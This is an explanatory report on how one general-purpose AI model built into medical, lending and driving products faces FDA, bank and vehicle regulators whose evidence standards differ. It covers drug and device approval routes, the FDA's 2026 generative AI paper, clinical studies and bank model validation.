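# When one AI model falls under several regulators with different evidence standards

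## How one AI model comes under several regulators

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, and firms other than its developer build products on it. The agencies that oversee those products, most of which are older than the technology, regulate fields such as medical devices, banking or cars, and each has its own rules about what counts as proof that a product is safe. When products in several of these fields use the same model, the firms involved have to satisfy several agencies, and evidence that is enough for one may be of little use to another.

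The *base model* is the general-purpose model as its developer supplies it, before anyone builds it into a product. A *deployed system* is a product or service that a firm builds on a base model for a particular use. It has its own prompts (standing instructions to the model), tools, safeguards and users. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable base models of its time.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that further training and prompting can make the same model behave very differently, even on what looks like the same task. Tests of the base model alone are therefore a weak guide to how a finished product built on it will perform.

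### One model in three products

Three firms build products on Alder, a hypothetical base model. A software firm uses it in an app that gives clinical advice. A bank uses it in an agent that collects a borrower's documents and recommends whether to lend. A carmaker uses it in driving software to interpret the vehicle's surroundings and propose manoeuvres. Each firm adds its own prompts, tools and safeguards, but all three products use the same trained model. When Alder's developer updates it, all three may change.

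| Deployed system | US bodies that could claim it | Ground of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice app | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); Federal Trade Commission, over advertising | The purpose for which the firm offers the app |
| Bank's loan agent | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Federal Reserve or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), depending on the type of bank; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, over consumer lending law | The firm that uses the agent |
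| Driving software | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA); state authorities, over who or what may drive on their roads | The vehicle that contains the software |

Small changes to a product can bring it under an agency's authority or take it out. US law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies. It must support or advise a health professional. And it must let that professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

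An Alder app that summarises treatment guidelines for doctors and shows its reasons could meet all four conditions for the exclusion. If the firm adds a feature that examines photographs of moles, that feature is a device. If the firm sells the app to patients, the exclusion no longer applies, because it covers only advice to professionals. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some software that it considers low-risk.

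Oversight of the loan agent starts with the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, reported in May 2025 that financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations. In a podcast on the same work, a GAO speaker explained that fair-lending rules apply equally whether a lender uses AI or paper and pencil. This oversight may not extend to the lender's technology suppliers. If a credit union ran the loan agent, its regulator would be the National Credit Union Administration, which GAO noted has no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. Congress had not granted it that authority by February 2025.

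A regulator with authority over a firm may still lack detailed rules for the firm's model. In April 2026 the three banking agencies jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), their main text on how banks should check their models. The OCC announced that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. Examiners can still question the bank about its loan agent, but without the guidance they would normally use.

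### Why most regulators start from the use

*Intended use* means the purpose for which a maker offers a product. In US device law it depends on what the responsible firm actually intends, and the firm's own description is only part of the evidence. Under the federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), evidence of intent can also come from advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. A later seller can also give a product a new intended use, and must then label it accordingly. On that logic, the software firm supplies the medical purpose that the base model lacked when it offers Alder as a source of clinical advice.

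FDA staff took much the same view in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers. They wrote that developers do not generally intend base models for use as devices, and that other firms usually adapt one base model to many applications, only some of which are devices. For example, one base model could support both a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the resulting report. The staff also acknowledged that a product that will answer almost anything may have no clear intended use, which makes it hard for the agency to classify its risk.

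Alder's developer is probably outside device law, but its position is less secure than it looks. The rule on intended use allows an inference of intent when a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise. A firm is exempt from this if its only link to an unapproved use is knowing that health professionals use the device that way, but the exception covers only products the FDA has already authorised or exempted as devices, and a base model is neither. A developer that knows patients consult its model about their symptoms therefore cannot rely solely on the fact that it does not advertise the model for medical use.

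For now, the FDA seems to be keeping its focus on the finished product. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August 2026 paper, the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also interprets the paper to mean that reviewers would judge the user-facing device on its intended use and in proportion to its risk. The FDA's own page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as a basis for discussion and not even draft guidance.

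There is also a principled case for regulating a model's uses rather than the model itself. Wang and colleagues argue that the uses of a general-purpose model share no common purpose or harm. A children's story, a legal brief and a credit decision go wrong in different ways. A rule that applies to the model itself has to ignore those differences and rely on properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which predict harm poorly. They would allow rules based on such properties only where rules about uses are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the harms.

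*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this approach can miss dangers in the model itself. Training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. The same applies to ordinary faults. Suppose Alder sometimes misreads numbers in scanned documents. The app might then state a wrong dose and the loan agent a wrong income. The FDA would see a medical error and the bank examiner a lending error, and neither would have an obvious reason to look for the common cause. There is a good case for starting from the use, but it leaves open who should examine the model that the products share.

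### What an evidence standard contains

An *evidence standard* is what a regulator must be shown, by whom, when and with how much certainty, before or while a product is in use. Five questions are enough to describe one:

1. **What does the regulator assess?** It may be the base model, the deployed system or the firm that runs it.
2. **Who must prove the case?** It may be the maker, a separate team inside the firm that uses the product, an outside laboratory or the agency's own staff.
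3. **When?** Evidence may be due before sale, at the point of sale or throughout use.
4. **To what certainty?** A regulator may want a statistical result from a trial, a reasoned judgement on paper or a pass in a fixed test.
5. **What happens after a change?** A new version may need fresh approval, an internal check or nothing at all unless something goes wrong.

According to Covington, the FDA asks in its 2026 paper whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

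The fifth question is hard to answer for any product that runs on another company's model. Alder's developer may update the model on its own schedule, and the three firms that depend on it may learn of the change late or not at all. The FDA has asked for views on how device makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to such updates.

### Three forms of oversight

Under *premarket approval*, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. The firm must supply that evidence, and uncertainty delays the sale. In US medical device law, the term also refers to the strictest route to market, which most devices do not have to take.

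Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that a product meets the standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. In the United States, NHTSA writes safety standards for cars, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency tests some of them, investigates defects and can order recalls. No federal official has to approve the carmaker's use of Alder before the cars go on sale. The system therefore depends heavily on the quality of the standards and on how quickly the agency learns of failures.

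*Supervision* means inspecting a firm continually instead of approving each of its products. Bank examiners return repeatedly to the same institutions and can ask about anything that bears on their soundness or legal compliance. Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that regulators told GAO they typically review AI within these broader examinations. An examiner might spend a week on the bank's lending and only part of a day on the loan agent.

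Agencies mix these forms (the FDA also inspects factories), but each has a main one, which determines when evidence is due. The app's maker may need results before its first sale, while the bank can start using the loan agent and defend it at the next examination.

### How much of the law works through sectors

Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty "middle powers" gives a measure of how far governments rely on sector regulators for general-purpose AI. They define middle powers as jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of frontier models. The sample includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

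Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. They included only those that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such models in their provisions. They recorded provisions in four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search of a jurisdiction found nothing in an area. A language model helped with most of the extraction, a researcher checked every field against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

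The search found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions that address one of the four areas. Twenty-five of the instruments, about a quarter, govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the provisions, also about a quarter. Financial services account for 21 of the 97 and health for eight, all of them in Singapore. The nine sectors covered do not include road vehicles. The single-sector instruments come from ten of the 20 jurisdictions.

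These figures show that rules written with general-purpose AI in mind are regularly made through sector law. The other three quarters do not necessarily regulate base models, since many cross-sector rules also concern uses. Of the 127 prohibitions in the whole collection, 90 address a use and only 24 a capability. Sector rules seldom address the base model. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions make the model itself the object of evaluation, and none of the four is enforceable.

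The count almost certainly understates how many regulators could claim authority over a product like the loan agent. The study excludes any banking statute or vehicle standard that never mentions general-purpose AI, even if it firmly applies to a system that contains such a model. Vehicles are probably missing more because of this selection rule than because of any lack of vehicle law.

The count is also a poor guide to how strong the rules are. The researchers generally made one record for each section of a document, so a long strategy paper can add more to the count than a short statute. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The researchers chose the sample for its range and warn against generalising from it. They did not study what happens in practice, and they leave to future work whether a company operating in several markets could comply with all the duties at once.

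### Duplicated requests, different questions and incompatible demands

That last question needs some care, because complaints about overlapping regulation often run together three situations with different remedies.

Sometimes two agencies want the same information. The FDA's reviewers and the bank's examiners may both ask what data went into Alder, which version is running and how its developer tests updates. A shared document could answer both agencies and avoid most of the duplicated work of preparing the answers and persuading the developer to hand over trade secrets.

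More often the agencies ask different questions. One may ask whether patients come to harm by following the app's advice, and another whether the bank can give a refused borrower the true reasons. Even a good clinical study does not answer the second question. Authorities can also ask different questions about a single risk. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control over an AI system: Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a working off switch, India wants human approval of critical actions, and the European Union's code of practice has developers commit not to proceed in certain circumstances. These approaches call for different evidence, but a careful developer could plausibly satisfy all four.

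Two agencies' demands are incompatible only when no course of action would satisfy both. For example, one agency might forbid any change to a version of Alder while another orders the developer to change that version immediately. A shared file can't resolve such a conflict, so one agency has to withdraw or change its demand, or someone with authority over both has to decide. If the developer can lawfully run two versions, or meet the stricter of two standards everywhere, the demands are expensive but compatible.

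By this test, some conflicts are milder than they look. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, while South Korea's threshold is 10^26 and comes with two further conditions. A model whose training took 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the European presumption but outside the Korean class, and its developer can carry out the European duties without breaking any Korean rule. Schwab and colleagues suggest that the gap between the thresholds may be a sign of incompatible duties, but the gap alone does not establish that.

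## Clinical studies and test results: drugs and medical devices

The FDA reviews both drugs and medical devices, but US law sets a different evidence standard for each. The maker of a new drug must show by experiment that the drug works, while the makers of most devices that need review must show only that their product compares well enough with one already on the market. Drug companies use AI models to produce or analyse data for their applications, and device makers build them into products, so the agency encounters AI models in both kinds of review.

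### Drugs

Before it approves a drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims. By statute, this evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has that effect. A well-controlled investigation usually compares patients who take the drug with others who take a placebo, a different dose or an established treatment. In the strongest version, researchers assign patients to groups at random, and neither patients nor doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the drug.

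A good trial of this kind shows that a drug helps on average, at a given dose, in patients like those who took part. A trial of a few thousand people can easily miss rare side effects. But its result stays relevant because next year's tablets will contain the same molecule, whereas an app built on Alder may use a different model by then.

For decades the FDA generally expected two such trials. Since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one, backed by confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would become the default.

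### Devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in Class III, the riskiest, need premarket approval. To get it, the maker must give the agency "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under FDA regulations, the probable benefits must outweigh the probable risks, and a significant portion of the intended patients must get clinically significant results. The agency accepts a wider range of evidence than it does for drugs, including partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories. One reason is that a blinded trial with a sham implant is often impractical or unethical.

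Most other devices that need review take the 510(k) route. The maker picks a device that is already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough. Because the result is a comparison, it can be only as informative as the evidence behind the predicate. The American Hospital Association says more than 96 percent of AI-enabled devices are cleared this way, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

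A device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can use a third route, called De Novo, in which the maker directly shows reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants the request, later makers can claim equivalence to that device. The evidence for the first generative AI device of a given type could therefore set the standard for later ones.

It isn't entirely clear whether the FDA has authorised a device enabled by generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a narrow language-model function. The two accounts may differ only in what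 they count as a generative AI device. Innolitics says the product converses with patients but follows a fixed protocol underneath. In their 2024 briefing, FDA staff counted a device as generative only if generative AI was integral to its output or functionality, and the agency may not consider the conversation integral.

### Planned changes to a device

A device maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that changes often, the FDA can instead accept a *change control plan*, which lists in advance the changes that will need no new review. Covington dates the first such plan to 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

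A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews it with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes if each passes its tests, but has to go back to the agency for other significant changes.

The plan for the Alder app might let the firm move to a newer version of the base model if the app makes no more dosing errors and misses no more emergencies than before on a fixed set of cases. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such a broad plan, since a new base model can change all of the app's behaviour at once. The plan would also work only if the firm controls when the switch happens. If Alder's developer replaces the model overnight, patients will be using the new version before anyone has run the tests. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and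 notice of changes, and in 2024 it asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced update.

The FDA has not decided how to treat such updates. The options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

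### AI in a drug application

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI for discovering drugs or for speeding up a company's internal work.

The draft is based on *credibility*, which means evidence-backed trust in a model's performance for a particular *context of use*. The context of use is the model's exact role in answering a particular question. The company defines the question and the context, assesses the risk, plans and runs tests, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision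 would be.

One of the FDA's examples concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The decision would depend largely on the model, and a mistake could be fatal, so the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. If that evidence is too weak, the company can run more tests or rely less on the model by also using other evidence to decide who goes home.

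The framework still appears to be a draft. Covington described it as one on 24 August 2026, nineteen months after its publication. More than 100 stakeholders had responded to it, and Medtech Insight's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development* reports that they asked for further guidance.

One agency can therefore hold the same model to two standards. Suppose the drug company uses Alder to choose which participants go home, and a software firm sells hospitals an Alder tool that does the same for patients once the drug is on the market. The drug company has to show that Alder's predictions are credible for one question in one trial. It isn't selling the model, and once the trial is over, an update to Alder can't change the data. The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug works, however credible the model is.

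The software firm's tool is probably a device. The firm has to show that the tool is safe and effective, or equivalent to a predicate device, when staff at many hospitals use it, and the firm remains responsible for the tool as Alder changes. A test of Alder's accuracy on similar patients could be useful in both reviews, but a favourable decision in one would not determine the outcome of the other.

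### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published its discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA states that it sets no expectations for evidence in future submissions and doesn't address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The agency's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

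Reviewers have traditionally relied on tests across a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. The centre thinks this method may not work for generative devices, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (paper quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

*GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments on the paper and describes their advice as widely varied.

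#### Two axes of risk

The centre proposes to rate each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information that doesn't direct the user, through giving information that does and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher a function rates on both scales, the more evidence the centre might want.

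Innolitics lists some of the centre's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain carries a lot, although both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The centre would judge how directive advice is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its rating. It would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chatbot may start with general information and end by telling the patient what to do.

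In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales as a guide to evidence but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, makers could describe similar devices differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It also warns that the grid could become an unofficial classification system, with sharp boundaries that makers design around. FDA's paper leaves that possibility open because, as Covington points out, it doesn't specify how positions on the grid relate to the three existing device classes or how much scrutiny each would bring.

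The centre is also considering whether devices for patients are riskier than devices for professionals, because patients are less able to judge a doubtful answer. The Chamber objects to any such presumption. It wants the rating to depend on what happens between the output and a clinical decision, such as whether the output is information for a future appointment or advice to change a medicine immediately.

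#### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

For review before sale, the centre borrows from the way doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and skills and then supervise the doctor's practice, rather than testing every case that might come up. A generative device would likewise first go through *benchmarking*, a large set of standard tests away from patients, and then *clinical confirmation* under real or realistic conditions.

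The benchmarks would cover ten elements, chosen to suit the device. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skills, such as gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly. Two test whether performance holds up when the wording changes and across different groups of patients. The last applies to agents that carry out several steps by themselves. Errors in either direction count, so a device would fail if it sent everyone to the emergency department or if it sent nobody.

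Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that makers would fix the tests, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance. This makes it harder to choose a favourable standard after seeing the results. The judges, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the base model's developer. Innolitics favours language-model judges because they need less expert work. Experts could mark 1,000 reports by hand to train one, instead of marking 10,000. But a judge built on Alder might have the same weaknesses as Alder and pass the app's mistakes.

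The questions in a public test set may have been in the model's training data, most models may already score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble the device's patients. Lenz raises an earlier question that the paper does not discuss, which is how a maker should derive pass marks for a product that has variable outputs and may be continuously adjusted.

The Chamber would stop describing devices in terms of competency and have makers show how well a device performs specific tasks under defined conditions. The centre's position is close to this in practice, since it would also choose tests by intended use. The two differ more in what they would infer from a pass. A doctor who manages a difficult case well can usually be trusted with an easier one, because human skills tend to be correlated. A language model's score is weaker evidence about cases outside the test, because the model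 can pass a hard case and still fail an easy one.

Clinical confirmation is meant to find what the benchmarks miss. The centre describes five forms, each of which omits something, and Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Form | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The maker runs the device on inputs from real past patients | How anyone would respond to the output |
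| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live clinic, but staff do not use its output | Any effect on decisions |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients and talk to the device | How untrained people describe their symptoms |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Whether patients understand it and act on it |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use the device, sometimes with random assignment | Rare harms and the effects of later versions |

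The centre suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the centre might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that other devices have used them. She expects sample sizes and statistics to be the hard part.

### What happens when the public uses the model

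The best-known evidence on whether benchmarks could replace testing with real users comes from a preregistered randomised study. Bean, Payne and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use any method they would normally use at home.

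| | Right condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% on average |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. Some users left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition (GPT-4o did so in about two-thirds of its conversations), but many users did not include it in their final answer.

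The researchers also replaced the people with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients found a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time, so testing with them alone would have missed much of the problem.

The study tested models from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out missing details. The participants only imagined being ill, and they used general chatbots rather than a medical product designed for patients. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a device submitted now would perform. The gap between model and user matters more, because no one could have predicted it from the models' results alone.

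For a patient-facing app, this is a strong argument against relying on benchmarks, even when the firm adds some clinical confirmation. Retrospective evaluation, shadow deployment and clinician adjudication all assess the output, so they could miss a failure that happens when a patient reads it. Tests with trained actors are closer to real use, but the actors know which symptoms to report. Only a study with ordinary users would reliably reveal the problem. Such a study need not be a large trial of health outcomes, since Bean and colleagues found the gap using written scenarios. Their results also support the centre's concern that patients may be less able to use an output safely, at least until a maker shows otherwise.

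Newer studies suggest that a product designed around its users can do better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on GPT-4o, that checked their notes and warned of possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Clinicians ignored many of the warnings at first, and the clinics had to coach them to use the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups.

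*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two medical centres in China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and prepared a summary for the doctor. Consultations were 29 percent shorter than for patients who didn't use the chatbot, and both doctors and patients rated communication more highly. Patients used the language model successfully, but they only had to answer its questions. A doctor still made the decisions, so neither result would justify an app that advises patients without one.

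### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

If the centre accepts more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards, a maker might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The centre asks whether supervisory software could do some of this work.

Innolitics argues strongly for trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward, which would help the companies it advises. In its view, a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring continues after the model and its users have changed, and it can find failures that nobody predicted.

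That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for requiring less evidence before sale. Monitoring finds harm only after patients have been exposed to it. It also usually has no control group, so a firm may see that some users became seriously ill without knowing whether its app made things worse. The Alder app's maker can review what the app told a patient at home but may never learn what the patient did next. Accepting less evidence before sale in return for monitoring makes more sense for functions with limited consequences, or where a clinic records outcomes, than for emergency advice to people on their own.

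The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive reports that its TEMPO pilot exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

People who support monitoring in principle may still disagree about who should do it. Before the discussion paper came out, the FDA had asked for views on measuring how AI devices perform in use, with comments due in December 2025. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements. If companies secured lighter review before sale and avoided firm duties afterwards, the FDA would have less evidence. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Under current quality rules, a design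 change after release triggers new checks, but a generative device's performance can drift without a design change.

Health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but don't always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools they use. For the Alder app, "the maker" means two companies. The app firm knows its patients and instructions, and Alder's developer knows the training data and when the next update is due. The FDA's paper would leave the app firm responsible for proving the device and invite the developer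 to share what it knows through a voluntary, confidential master file.

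## Validation records and stated reasons: banks and lenders

A US bank can start using a new lending model without agency approval. The bank keeps a file on how it built, tested and monitored the model, and examiners judge the model largely by reading that file and questioning the people responsible. Lending law also gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons, regardless of how well the model predicts. The bank's loan agent, built on Alder, has to meet both requirements.

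### Validating a credit-scoring model

*Model validation* is a bank's check, independent of the developers, that a model is soundly built and performs as intended. The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Suppose the bank builds a scorecard from 200,000 past loans. Applicants earn points for things such as a steady job or a clean payment record, and the total predicts how likely they are to fall 90 days behind within two years.

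*Conceptual soundness* means that the model's design makes sense. Validators examine the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. They might ask whether the 200,000 loans are a fair sample, since the bank never learns how the people it refused would have repaid. They would also want results on loans that the developers did not use to build the scorecard, including some from a later period.

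*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with results. If the scorecard gives 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default each, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is about 14, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 320 defaults. Either the model is wrong or the economy has changed. If defaults have risen evenly at every score, the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly and the bank can simply recalibrate it. If the rise is concentrated among, say, self-employed borrowers, the bank may have to rebuild it.

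*Ongoing monitoring* checks for changes in applicants, products or markets that could make the model unreliable. It can give a warning before borrowers default.

The agencies also describe *effective challenge*, which means criticism by people who know enough to find the faults and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The amount of work depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. Banks usually validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. No agency sets a pass mark, so each bank chooses its own thresholds. An examiner who thinks they are too loose criticises the bank's management rather than rejecting a product.

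### Which steps work on a closed base model

Alder's developer keeps the training data to itself, along with the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour. Banks have long bought models whose suppliers keep the code or data secret, and the April guidance says they should still try to understand such a model's design, development data and performance. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but its steps are useful for testing how much a bank could find out about Alder.

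| Step | The bank's own scorecard | The loan agent built on Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the design | Yes | Yes for the bank's prompts, tools and rules; for Alder, only what the developer discloses |
| Check the development data | Yes | Not without the developer's help |
| Test on unseen cases | Yes | Yes for new applications; doubtful for old ones |
| Compare predictions with results | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay, if the version stays the same |
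| Monitor performance | Yes | Yes for outputs, but the bank may not know when Alder changes |

Testing Alder on old applications is a problem because its training data may include how the loans turned out. If the bank uses a restaurant chain's 2022 loan application, and newspapers reported the chain's collapse in 2023, a correct prediction of default proves very little. The bank can remove names and other clues. It can also use only applications from after Alder's training data ends, but few of those loans will have had time to fail.

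The delay also matters more than it does for a scorecard, because the developer may replace Alder several times before two years of repayment records are in. The bank would then learn how a retired version performed. Staff can check within a day whether the agent copied an applicant's income correctly, but that doesn't test how well it judges credit risk.

A cautious bank could therefore have the agent collect documents and extract the figures, and use a conventional scorecard to make the prediction. The bank could validate the scorecard in the usual way and measure the agent's error rate against the documents, but it would lose whatever Alder's own judgement might have added.

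### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, states that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued their first joint guidance on model risk in April 2011 and that the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers know the 2011 guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that both banks and their service providers relied on it heavily.

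On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with narrower guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards flexible principles, with a narrower definition of a model. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models.

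In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance and leave it to a bank's own risk management to decide what controls suit any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The bank therefore still needs evidence for its loan agent, but it has to work out for itself what that evidence should be.

The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says a bank will not face criticism solely for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns banks not to rely too heavily on the "guidance" label, noting that GAO classed SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act although the agencies had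 issued it as guidance.

In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a public request for information on banks' use of AI. They do not seem to have done so. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list no such request up to 13 November. Troutman Pepper's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records an earlier request from five federal agencies in March 2021, before generative AI was common in banks.

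### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a new framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. The term includes tools that read payslips and does not imply that a system surpasses people.

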